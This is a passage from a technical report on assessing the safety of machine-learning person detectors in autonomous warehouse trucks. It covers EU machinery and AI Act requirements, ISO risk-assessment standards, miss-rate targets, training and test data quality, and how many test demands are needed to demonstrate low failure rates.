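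Enforcing a list of tasks is much harder than enforcing a map. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, argue that robot safety has concentrated on collisions and forces, while a robot with many tasks creates other hazards. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but doesn't say so. The robot would pour them with the same movement it uses for harmless liquids, so no limit on position, speed or force would stop it. In another of their examples, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

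In the policy paper *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) quote the rule on task and movement space and argue that nobody yet has a process for certifying robots that will move freely through homes, shops and schools. Cars are easier to certify because they usually stay on roads. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate these robots. The paper reviews laws and standards and has no evidence from the laboratories, but the difficulty it describes follows from the five steps, since a manufacturer can't list the hazards of unknown tasks.

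One proposal is a safety gate that assesses each task when the robot receives it, which would move part of the risk assessment out of the factory. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes its definition of safety from the machinery standard ISO 12100 and gives each hazard a source, one of five severities and one of four types: physical, psychological, operational or consequential. The manufacturer would still have to show before sale that the gate stops dangerous tasks, and the number of possible tasks is unlimited. For now, a manufacturer can defend an assessment only for tasks that it has specified and can restrict the robot to.

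### Finding the hazards

In ISO 12100, a person exposed to a hazard is in a hazardous situation, which can lead to harm. The moving mass of the loaded truck is a hazard, a person in its path is in a hazardous situation, and the harm might be a leg crushed against a rack. The detector is a measure meant to interrupt this sequence. Its errors are therefore reasons why a known hazard may injure someone, rather than hazards in themselves.

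The manufacturer has to look for hazards over the truck's whole life, including transport, assembly and scrapping. Section 3.5.1 mentions collisions while a machine drives itself to a charging station. The detector can also create hazards by braking the truck when nobody is there. A sudden stop can throw a load off the forks, and workers who are tired of false stops may tape over a camera. Making the detector more sensitive to reduce misses usually causes more false stops, so engineers have to assess both together.

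Failure mode and effects analysis is a common tool for this work. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up method in which engineers go through potential failures and work out the causes and effects of each. Dassa (2026), in *Standards and Safety*, gives an example from the particle physics laboratory CERN, where engineers scored each failure of a cooling vessel from 1 to 4 for severity, probability and detection, and multiplied the three scores. They took further measures if the product exceeded 8 or if any single score was 4. A leak had a product of only 4, but because its severity was 4, they sized a safety valve for it. Dassa points out that such scores are comparable only within the same analysis.

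On the truck, this works well for a broken camera or a worn brake, but less well for the network, which has no parts with known ways of failing. A team could list "fails to detect a crouching person" as a failure, but its probability score would be a guess until somebody tested the network. The team would do better to start from the operating limits, consider how the detector could miss a person under the conditions in each row, and then combine the rows. Five postures, four kinds of lighting, six kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment already give 360 combinations.

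*Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* finds that ISO 12100 and the 2006 Machinery Directive lack guidelines for intelligent and collaborative robots.

### Hardware faults, software errors and insufficient performance

The truck can fail to brake for a person for three different reasons. One is a hardware fault, such as a broken camera cable. Engineers can't predict when a cable will break, but they can estimate how often it happens from experience with similar cables. Section 1.4.3 requires a protective device to stop the moving parts when one of its components fails, and a control system can easily detect that a camera has stopped sending data.

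A software error might be a line of code that confuses the left camera with the right one. A colleague who compares the code with its specification can find and correct the programmer's mistake.

Insufficient performance means the network calculates correctly but still gives a crouching person too low a score. No component has failed, so the rule in section 1.4.3 doesn't help and the truck keeps moving.

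ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report usually cited as ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors can eliminate. Insufficient performance fits this definition, because a fixed network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same picture. But the usual measures against systematic failures depend on a specification, and the network has none. For performance limits, the report refers to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles.

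The difference affects what the manufacturer should do, because a second computer running the same network protects against a hardware fault in the first but will make the same mistake about the same picture. Section 1.2.1 should cover a weak model, since it opens with a general duty to design control systems so that they prevent hazardous situations. The section also says that faults in the hardware or logic, and errors in the logic, must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer could argue that a weak model is neither a fault nor an error, but the general duty should still apply.

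### A catalogue of risk sources from the AI Act

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of reasons why a learned function may perform badly. The paper splits Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 directly concern a risk specific to AI, while 40 prescribe organisational processes and 20 prescribe documentation. Two researchers then compiled a list of 40 risk sources from the raters' notes. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 the interaction between people and the system, and 10 technical weaknesses and attacks.

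For the truck, the useful entries in the list include unrepresentative data, inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and automation bias, which is the tendency of people to rely too much on a system. Warehouse workers, for example, could stop looking before they cross an aisle because the trucks have always braked. The list should stay relevant because by August 2028 the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect these articles.

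Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum. It omits one of the most obvious risks for a warehouse truck, distribution shift, which occurs when conditions in use move away from those in the training data, for instance because a customer introduces new uniforms. All four raters had backgrounds in AI engineering or research and worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concern AI-specific risks. The list is a reasonable prompt for a hazard meeting, but the team still has to trace each entry to a situation in which the truck could hurt someone.

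### What the standards contribute

ISO 12100 provides the general method for risk assessment and risk reduction in machinery, including the vocabulary and the order of protective measures. The current edition dates from 2010. According to Certifico, an Italian trade site, the European version is not harmonised under the Machinery Regulation and doesn't cover all of its requirements. A manufacturer can still use the method, but gets no presumption of conformity from it.

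A new edition is late. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists a July 2026 draft that was open for comment until 14 September. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the entry for an earlier draft, gives a publication date of 25 April 2027, three months after the Regulation begins to apply. That date was optimistic even before another round of comments. In an article on AI in machinery, IBF Solutions reports that the draft's section on risk assessment addresses the unintended, self-developing behaviour of AI.

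ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to apply ISO 12100 to machine learning. Its first edition, from January 2021, is still the only one, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged as *Safety of machinery* (2022). The document is short, and its few examples include packaging robots, precise herbicide spraying and the removal of laser-cut parts, where learning has no safety implications, and driverless vehicles that work without a fence, where it does. The report would help with a learned route planner that stays within specified limits, but it doesn't cover the truck's person detector because it excludes safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems.

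ISO/IEC TR 5469, first published in January 2024, covers learned safety functions. It sorts uses of AI by type of technology and by how much the system's safety depends on the AI. It also lists properties to examine, such as transparency and resilience to deliberate attacks, and describes possible protective measures, such as a conventional function that supervises the learned one. ISO/IEC observe that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some of them explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, the document provides information but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to have met. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 3 of the new TS 22440 series, is meant to supply examples of application, but it was still a committee draft in April 2026.

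None of the three documents gives an acceptable miss rate for a person detector. A manufacturer who wants a figure has to derive it from a standard for conventional control systems.

### A number for the truck

Machine builders commonly use ISO 13849-1 for the safety-related parts of control systems. It has five performance levels, from a to e, with e the strictest. Engineers choose the level by judging how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. The truck can injure someone permanently and people share its aisles all day, but they can usually step away from a slow vehicle, so it needs level d. If they could not get away, it would need level e, which is ten times stricter.

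Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. At two demands an hour, a million hours contain two million demands, and the truck may fail on at most one of them:

10⁻⁶ failures per hour ÷ 2 demands per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per demand

That is 5 misses in 10 million demands. It applies to the whole safety function, which in this truck includes a laser scanner as well as the camera. The truck fails to brake only if both of them miss the person. Suppose the scanner misses 1 demand in 1,000, perhaps because it scans a flat plane near the floor and somebody is leaning into the aisle above it. If the two devices fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so the camera's share is:

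5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The camera may therefore miss 5 demands in 10,000. A manufacturer could check that figure with thousands of staged demands, whereas checking the combined figure directly would take millions.

The demand rate belongs in the operating limits because it strongly affects the camera's permitted miss rate. If a busy customer creates twenty demands an hour, the camera is allowed to miss only 5 in 100,000. The calculation also sets nothing aside for failures of the brakes and the control electronics. If these take up half the allowance, the camera's share falls to 2.5 in 10,000 at the original demand rate. If glare or a stack of pallets can defeat the camera and the scanner together, multiplying their miss rates is wrong. The manufacturer can't relax the target because people often jump aside, since the choice of level d already accounts for that possibility.

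### Errors that recur under the same conditions

The main objection to this calculation is that the hourly rates in ISO 13849-1 were made for random hardware failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes the same distinction between hardware and software in aviation, where engineers set numerical failure targets only for hardware. For software, the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a more rigorous development process the more damage an error would do.

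Suppose, for example, that the truck's camera misses everyone who stands in front of low sun and nobody else, and that this happens on 5 in 10,000 demands across all customers, which is exactly the camera's target. In one warehouse, where the loading door faces west, low sun might affect 1 demand in 20. With the same scanner, the truck there fails on 5 in 100,000 demands, or about once in 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times the permitted rate. The same evening shift bears that risk every day. Failures from worn relays would be spread much more evenly.

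It is still reasonable to use probabilities, because although a fixed network doesn't behave randomly, the pictures it receives vary in ways that nobody can predict individually. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong. A miss rate in this sense depends on both the network and the workplace. The truck's manufacturer could therefore set a separate target for each important condition, such as low sun or crouching people, so that good results in other conditions can't hide a weakness.

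### A worked case from aviation

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, uses these probabilities to turn a safety target for a whole system into a requirement for its neural network. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. The system detects "No Entry" signs with a camera and warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The example covers only the warning, and the pilots remain the main protection. An earlier safety assessment therefore classed a failure of the warning as minor, which in aviation allows one failure per thousand flight hours.

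The method goes from the top down:

1. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, gives sign detection an allowance of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
2. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilots' reaction time determine how long the system has to recognise a sign. In this case the network can process 12 images.
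3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so a failure requires at least 7 misses.
4. If each image has the same miss probability *p*, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12. Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.

The allowance of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a miss rate per image of *p* = 0.124. Pai sets a stricter limit of 0.1, which lets the network miss the sign in one image out of ten. At that rate, the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000 taxi operations, a quarter of the allowance. Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error rate closely enough would take at least 26,393 independent images. The results depend considerably on the choice of model. An earlier study of the same system, which used a different probability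 formula and a threshold of five detections, arrived at a miss rate of 0.19 per image.

The weak point, as Pai acknowledges, is the assumption that errors in successive images are independent. Successive images show the same sign from nearly the same place, so a network that misses it in one image will often miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 answers are always the same, a miss rate of one in ten per image means that the system fails on one taxi operation in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate.

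Pai replies that the random model serves only to set the requirements, not to verify them, and that engineers have to test the finished system on realistic, dependent image sequences. This is a sound answer as long as they test the requirement for the whole taxi operation as well as the one for single images, because a network that met only the latter could still be dangerous. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic.

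The same method applies to the truck. Suppose that its camera also takes 12 pictures during a demand and that the truck brakes after 6 detections. If the pictures were independent, the network could miss the person in about one picture out of seven and still keep misses to 5 in 10,000 demands. If all 12 answers were always the same, it could miss the person in only 5 pictures out of 10,000. The actual limit lies somewhere between these figures, and the manufacturer can find it only by testing the network on sequences of people in real aisles. The manufacturer should therefore set the binding target per demand and treat any figure per picture as a goal for the developers.

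## Assessing the training and test data

The truck's manufacturer trains the network on one set of labelled recordings and counts its misses on another. Faults in either set can make the truck more dangerous than its test results suggest. If the training data include no kneeling people, the network may fail to detect them, and if the test data have the same gap, nobody will find out before the truck is sold.

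### Describing data and meeting a standard of quality

Annex IV of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists what the technical file must contain. Point (n) of Part A covers "sensor-fed, remotely-driven, or autonomous" machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data. For such machinery, the file must describe, "where appropriate", the general characteristics, capabilities and limitations of the system, the data, and the development, testing and validation processes.

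Point (n) does not mention machine learning, so it covers the truck's camera network however a court reads "self-evolving behaviour", and the laser scanner too. "Where appropriate" leaves some discretion, but it is hard to see how a manufacturer could justify omitting the data for a detector whose behaviour comes from them.

Point (n) is weak because it requires only a description. A manufacturer could comply by accurately describing a poor dataset, although the truck might then fail the safety requirements in Annex III. National authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of safety software, but the Regulation defines source code as software in a human-readable programming language. The network's millions of numbers and its training pictures do not fit that definition.

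Article 10 of the AI Act sets criteria for data quality. It no longer applies to machinery directly, but the Commission's coming delegated acts must reflect it. The European Commission's online *Article 10* gives the current text, including the amendments of July 2026.

| | Machinery Regulation, Annex IV, point (n) | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Describe the data and the processes | Use data that meet quality criteria, and manage them suitably |
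| Quality | No criterion | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| Place of use | Not mentioned | Data must take account of the setting in which the system will work |
| People | Not mentioned | Suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned, and a check for biases that could affect health and safety |
| Gaps | Describe limitations | Identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them |
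| Effect on the truck | From 20 January 2027 | Through new requirements due by 2 August 2028, if the detector is high-risk |

Article 10 requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but the European Commission's summary above the article omits that qualification. The qualification is realistic, since large datasets nearly always contain some mistakes. But it also means that a manufacturer could satisfy Article 10 with data too inaccurate to support the truck's target.

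The AI Act lists more documents than point (n). Its list, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, includes the origin of the data, how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 11 of the AI Act refers to this list, so the delegated acts should reflect it in some form. However, the Commission's new power extends only to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, so it would have to put any such duty among the essential requirements there and leave point (n) unchanged. A manufacturer compiling a file in 2027 would still do well to follow the longer list, because it covers most of what an examiner needs to judge the data.

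### From operating limits to data requirements

Neither law explains how to decide what data a particular machine needs. The University of York has a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) contains the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same group, gives a newer account with a worked example.

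The third of AMLAS's six stages deals with data. Engineers write requirements for four properties of the data, explain why these requirements are sufficient, collect the data and then check that the data meet the requirements. The worked example is a car that has to recognise stop signs. The last column below gives invented requirements for the same four properties, applied to the truck.

| Property | Meaning | Stop signs | Truck |
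|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the system will meet in use | Pictures representative of the car's own camera, showing signs found on UK roads | Recordings from the truck's camera height, in working warehouses |
| Completeness | All the listed conditions appear | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, concealment and damage | Every posture in every kind of lighting |
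| Accuracy | Errors in recording, processing and labelling stay within limits | The marked box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labels include anyone up to half hidden |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code | Enough recordings of people lying down, although this is rare |

Paterson and colleagues describe how a team might show that the stop-sign data meet these requirements. The example is illustrative, but it shows how easily a team can weaken a requirement once it has the data. The pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain. In most of the remaining pictures, the signs stand on the right-hand side of the road, while British drivers usually see them on the left. The team also used a different camera, which it accepts because the resolution is identical and the performance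 comparable. Signs warning of particular animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class, which restores the balance only because the team no longer counts each type of animal sign separately.

The completeness requirement is the most ambitious. The six conditions have three or four levels each, giving 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, minus any that cannot occur. Paterson and colleagues report a check of the distribution of features, which showed too few pictures with heavy rain. A dataset could pass such a check on each condition separately and still contain no picture of heavy rain with low sun.

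### Where the recordings come from

Article 10 requires suitable practices for collecting data and recording their origin. For the truck, the manufacturer should note the warehouse, date, camera and driving speed for each recording, and whether it shows an actor or an ordinary worker. AMLAS has a data generation log for this purpose, in which the team also records why it made each choice. Without these notes, nobody can later tell, for instance, that every recording of a crouching person comes from the same afternoon.

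Ready-made data are cheap, but they may not match the conditions in which the detector will work. A public collection of street scenes may contain thousands of pedestrians, but most of them will be upright, outdoors and seen from the height of a car. A customer might offer security footage from a warehouse, but ceiling cameras show people from above. Where data are personal, Article 10 also requires attention to the original purpose of collection, which for security footage would be preventing theft rather than training a truck's detector. Either source might help with early training, but testing on it would reveal little about how the finished detector will perform on a truck.

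### Covering combinations of conditions

If the manufacturer describes each demand by five conditions (posture, lighting, clothing, the hidden part of the body, and distance), each with four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Staging each one with many different people would take months.

A common shortcut is pairwise coverage, in which every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of each other condition. Any two conditions have 16 pairs of levels, so at least 16 combinations are needed, and 16 are enough if they are chosen suitably. Each cell in the table below gives the clothing, the hidden part and the distance.

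| | Dim light | Normal light | Bright light | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | vest, none, 2 m | dark, legs, 3 m | light, one side, 4 m | patterned, head, 6 m |
| **Crouching** | dark, one side, 6 m | vest, head, 4 m | patterned, none, 3 m | light, legs, 2 m |
| **Kneeling** | light, head, 3 m | patterned, one side, 2 m | vest, legs, 6 m | dark, none, 4 m |
| **Lying** | patterned, legs, 4 m | light, none, 6 m | dark, head, 2 m | vest, one side, 3 m |

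Pairwise coverage finds weaknesses that depend on one or two conditions, such as a detector failing on crouching people in low sun, but it can miss those that depend on three. The table includes people lying in dim light, wearing dark clothing in dim light, and lying in dark clothing. None of its combinations includes all three conditions, although a person in dark clothing lying in a dim aisle is probably among the hardest cases for a camera. Five conditions with four levels each have 640 possible triples, and the 16 combinations cover 160 of them, or a quarter.

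Covering all the triples takes 64 well-chosen combinations, only a sixteenth of the full number. For a function that protects people, the extra work seems worthwhile. Engineers should also add combinations they have reason to fear. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues consult experts and add cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

A table of this kind cannot reveal a condition that was left out of it. If nobody thought of reflections in shrink-wrapped pallets, the data can cover every triple and still include no examples of them. One recording per combination is also too little to estimate reliably how often the detector fails there, because people differ in size, movement and appearance.

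### People the detector misses more often

As with low sun, a good average can hide a group of people for whom the detector works badly. Suppose it misses 0.5% of crouching people and 0.02% of everyone else. If 2% of demands involve someone crouching, the overall miss rate is:

0.02 × 0.5% + 0.98 × 0.02% ≈ 0.03%

That is well below the camera's limit of 0.05%. But the miss rate for crouching people is ten times the limit, and in a warehouse where 20% of demands involve crouching, the overall rate rises to about 0.12%.

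The manufacturer therefore needs enough recordings of each group to measure its miss rate, and needs to know how often each condition occurs in use. Measuring the rate for crouching people takes many more recordings of them than a normal day in a warehouse would supply. Pai, whose aviation example turned a safety target into a limit for a network, calls a careful description of how often conditions occur a key requirement for defining the operating domain. If half the test recordings show people crouching, the unweighted miss rate in this example is 0.26%, which does not match any real warehouse. The manufacturer has to weight each group's result by how often that group occurs in use, and should also report the results separately.

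Posture and clothing are easy to record, but some other characteristics are legally harder. To check whether the detector works equally well for wheelchair users or people with dark skin, the manufacturer has to record which people belong to these groups, and data protection law gives special protection to information about health and ethnic origin. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, lets providers process such information to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the information and delete it afterwards.

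Article 4a may not help the truck's manufacturer, because it is not among the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk systems in machinery. But Article 10 refers to Article 4a, so the delegated acts may include an equivalent. A safer course is to pay volunteers who explicitly consent to this use of their data, and who can also crouch, kneel and lie down on request.

### Checking the labels

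A label can be wrong because someone clicked the wrong button, or because the case was unclear. One labeller may mark a person at the edge of the aisle as standing in the truck's path, while another may not. Written rules with example pictures reduce such disagreements. Paterson and colleagues also recommend training labellers, and in their example the team checks a random sample of the labels.

Suppose the truck's test set contains 40,000 recordings, and an auditor checks 2,000 at random and finds 12 wrong labels, or 0.6%. That might well be the best the manufacturer could reasonably do, but the camera is allowed to miss only 0.05% of demands. Even if all 2,000 recordings were demands, the target would allow only one miss among them, compared with 12 wrong labels.

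Labelling errors can distort the measured miss rate in both directions. If the labeller marks a coat on a rack as a person, the test counts a miss when the detector correctly ignores it. If the labeller overlooks a person behind a pallet, the test does not treat the recording as a demand, and it does not count a miss if the detector also overlooks the person. The test set cannot establish a miss rate of 0.05% until someone corrects the labels.

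Correcting only the 12 wrong labels the auditor found would leave the errors in the rest of the set. If the sample's 0.6% error rate holds for all 40,000 recordings, about 240 labels are wrong. Given sampling error, the true number is probably between 120 and 420. The target allows at most 20 misses in the whole set.

The easiest remedy is to recheck every recording where the network and the label disagree. This finds errors like the coat on the rack, but misses any person whom both the labeller and the network overlooked. These missed errors make a dangerous detector look safe. They are also likely to be common, because a person who is hard for a camera network to detect is often hard for a tired labeller to spot.

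Labels are more reliable when a second labeller works without seeing the first one's answers. If each labeller makes mistakes on 0.6% of recordings and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 in 100,000. The mistakes will not be fully independent, however, because both labellers look at the same unclear pictures. Staged recordings largely avoid this problem. If a volunteer steps into the aisle at a scripted moment and a second camera overhead confirms it, the label does not depend on anyone recognising the volunteer in the truck's own pictures.

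Even if the auditor had found no errors in 2,000 recordings, the label error rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, three times the camera's target. A random audit is a good way to find careless labelling, but for a target this strict the manufacturer has to check every label in the test set.

### Keeping the test data separate

Leakage occurs when information from the test data enters development. Paterson and colleagues give it as the reason verification must be independent of development, but they do not measure how much it can distort a result.

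Leakage between training and test data happens easily with video. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second while someone crosses the aisle, and the engineers randomly assign 80% of all pictures to training and 20% to testing. Most test pictures have one neighbour taken a tenth of a second earlier and another a tenth of a second later. The chance that at least one of them is in the training data is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The network can then do well by memorising the crossing, so its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on people who are not in the training data. Splitting by recording is better, but the same workers, racks and lamps may still appear in both sets. The manufacturer should keep whole warehouses out of the training data, since the customer's warehouse will also be new to the network.

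Leakage can also come from using test scores to choose between models. Suppose engineers train 20 networks that each miss one demand in 1,000, which is twice the permitted rate. In a test with 2,000 demands, each network has about a 14% chance of missing none. If the results are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one network has a perfect score. Networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but the chosen network's score will still overstate its performance.

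AMLAS addresses this by requiring three data sets. Developers build the network with development data and use internal test data to choose among the candidates. They have no access to the third set, the verification data, until they consider a model ready for release. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic cases that are likely to cause errors, so this set does not have to be balanced or complete.

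Verification data provide an independent check only until the developers use them. If the data show that the network misses people in dark raincoats, the developers will want to see those recordings and improve the network with them. The recordings then become development data, and an independent check of the new version needs new ones. The manufacturer should budget for this from the beginning, and again for any model it retrains after the sale.

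### Known gaps

Some gaps will remain however carefully the manufacturer works. The file might record, for example, that the data contain only four wheelchair users, or no recordings below 100 lux although the operating limits go down to 50. Under Article 10, the manufacturer must consider how to address gaps that prevent compliance. Making more recordings is usually best. For the lighting gap, the manufacturer could instead raise the lower limit to 100 lux and have the light sensor stop the truck below it. It cannot narrow the limits to exclude wheelchair users, because the Regulation requires such trucks to protect any person nearby.

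Gaps in the data can also be filled with synthetic pictures, as the team in the stop-sign example does for heavy rain. The risk is modest in training, because tests with real rain can show whether it worked. It is larger in the test data, because a good result there shows only that the network works on simulated rain. Paterson and colleagues allow altered pictures in verification where real ones are unobtainable. A manufacturer who uses them should report those results separately from results on real recordings.

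### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its own approach, which it calls learning assurance. The main guidance is Issue 2 of a concept paper that EASA (2024) published in March 2024. EASA is now basing formal rules on it. The first proposal appeared on 10 November 2025, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). This proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

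In an outline for aviation authorities, EASA lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the quality and representativeness of the resulting dataset. These overlap heavily with the four data properties in AMLAS. EASA ties its controls to testing, monitoring in operation and version control, and requires a clear link to the safety assessment of the aircraft. AMLAS uses the same kind of evidence in a written argument, which makes a claim about each data property that others can challenge.

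For the truck, AMLAS is easier to adopt now than EASA's guidance. It was designed for autonomous systems in any industry, and it mainly addresses models like the truck's network, which is trained on labelled pictures before sale. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them under human oversight, but the truck has to brake without waiting for a person to act. AMLAS is voluntary, whereas EASA is a regulator whose rules will eventually bind the aviation industry. Following either gives a machine builder no presumption of conformity.

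AMLAS also leaves the hardest judgements to its users. It requires them to justify that the data are sufficient, but sets no general figure for the number of recordings, the coverage of combinations or the rate of wrong labels. Two teams could therefore follow every step and produce datasets of very different quality, though a reader who knows what to look for can see the difference in their written arguments.

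### What an outside checker can find out

A notified body that examines the truck's detector receives the technical file and a specimen. If the manufacturer has not followed harmonised standards, the body must carry out or commission suitable tests. The European Union's rules on type-examination do not mention access to training or test data.

The AI Act's own procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, is more explicit. It gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. But Annex VII is not among the provisions that the machinery delegated acts must reflect, so these powers may never apply to machinery. The notified body still has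 some leverage, because it must refuse a certificate if the design does not meet the requirements, and withholding the data makes refusal more likely.

Notified bodies for medical devices already expect to need such access. Their association, Team-NB, says in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that they will need manufacturers' datasets and, if necessary, independent ones for additional tests.

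How much the checker can learn depends on what it gets to see:

- Documents show where the data came from and which conditions they cover. If all the recordings come from two warehouses in summer, an examiner can see this in a few minutes. Documents cannot show whether the labels are right.
- Samples let the examiner estimate the rate of wrong labels, provided that the examiner draws them and not the manufacturer. With access to both the training and the test data, the examiner can also search for near-identical pictures. Samples cannot show how the network performs in places that the manufacturer never visited.
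- New recordings test the assumption that the manufacturer's data resemble the truck's future workplaces. They also expose leakage, because the network cannot have learned from pictures that did not exist during its development. If it does much worse on them than on the manufacturer's test set, something is wrong with that set or with its separation from training.

Even a modest number of new recordings is useful. Suppose the examiner stages 300 demands with people crouching in a warehouse that the manufacturer has never used. If the detector misses 2% of crouching people there, the examiner is almost certain to see at least one miss. If it misses 0.05%, the most the target allows, there is an 86% chance of seeing none. But the examiner would also see no misses more than half the time if the detector missed 0.2%, four times the limit.

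## Measuring the failure rate by testing

The truck's manufacturer has a target for the camera and has set aside some data for testing it. Engineers present the detector with many demands and count the misses. A good detector may well miss nobody in the test, but this does not show that its miss rate is zero, so the manufacturer needs to know how high the rate could still be.

### The rule of three

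Suppose the detector misses a share *p* of all demands, and the test demands are independent and typical of those in use. The probability that it doesn't miss a given demand is then 1 − *p*, and the probability that it misses none of *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the detector has a 37% chance of getting through 100 demands without a miss, so doing so is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Its chance of getting through 300 without a miss is only 5%.

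Engineers commonly use 5% as the cut-off. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* independent demands without a miss, the miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate above the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this detector meets the target, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

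If the test does produce misses, a larger number replaces the 3. It is about 4.7 for one miss and 6.3 for two.

### Test sizes for the truck

The table applies the rule to the truck's two targets, one for the whole safety function and one for the camera alone.

| | Whole safety function | Camera, with the scanner's share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted miss rate | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 10,000 |
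| Demands needed with no miss | 6 million | 6,000 |
| Demands needed with one miss | 9.5 million | 9,500 |
| Demands needed with two misses | 12.6 million | 12,600 |
| Operating hours for a test with no miss, at two demands an hour | 3 million | 3,000 |
| Duration with 100 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year | 7.5 years | About 3 days |

No manufacturer can run 100 trucks for 7.5 years before selling the first one. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show a fatality rate of about one in 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to cover that distance.

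Staging the demands saves time. If a volunteer steps into the aisle every two minutes, one truck can complete the camera's 6,000 demands in 200 hours. The 6 million demands for the whole function would still take 200,000 hours, and the engineers would have to keep varying the demands to avoid repeating the same few scenes.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector whose miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing 6,000 demands without a miss, and one whose miss rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. If the manufacturer plans for 9,500 demands and allows one miss, the detector at a tenth of the limit has a 92% chance of passing. But the manufacturer has to choose the plan beforehand. If it starts with the 6,000-demand test and extends it to 9,500 after a miss, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

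The number of samples needed also depends on the formula. Pai's figure of 26,393 images for the aircraft sign detector comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate but requires four times as many samples each time the tolerance is halved. Estimating the truck camera's miss rate to within 2.5 in 10,000 this way would take about 30 million demands. The rule of three needs far fewer because it only sets an upper limit and uses the fact that misses are rare.

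### The limit argument of 1993

The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates goes back to two papers on conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. It fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testing until the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

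Butler and Finelli classed failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour as ultrareliable and rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour as moderate. The truck's target of 10⁻⁶ per hour is in the moderate range, so its manufacturer needs years of testing rather than millennia.

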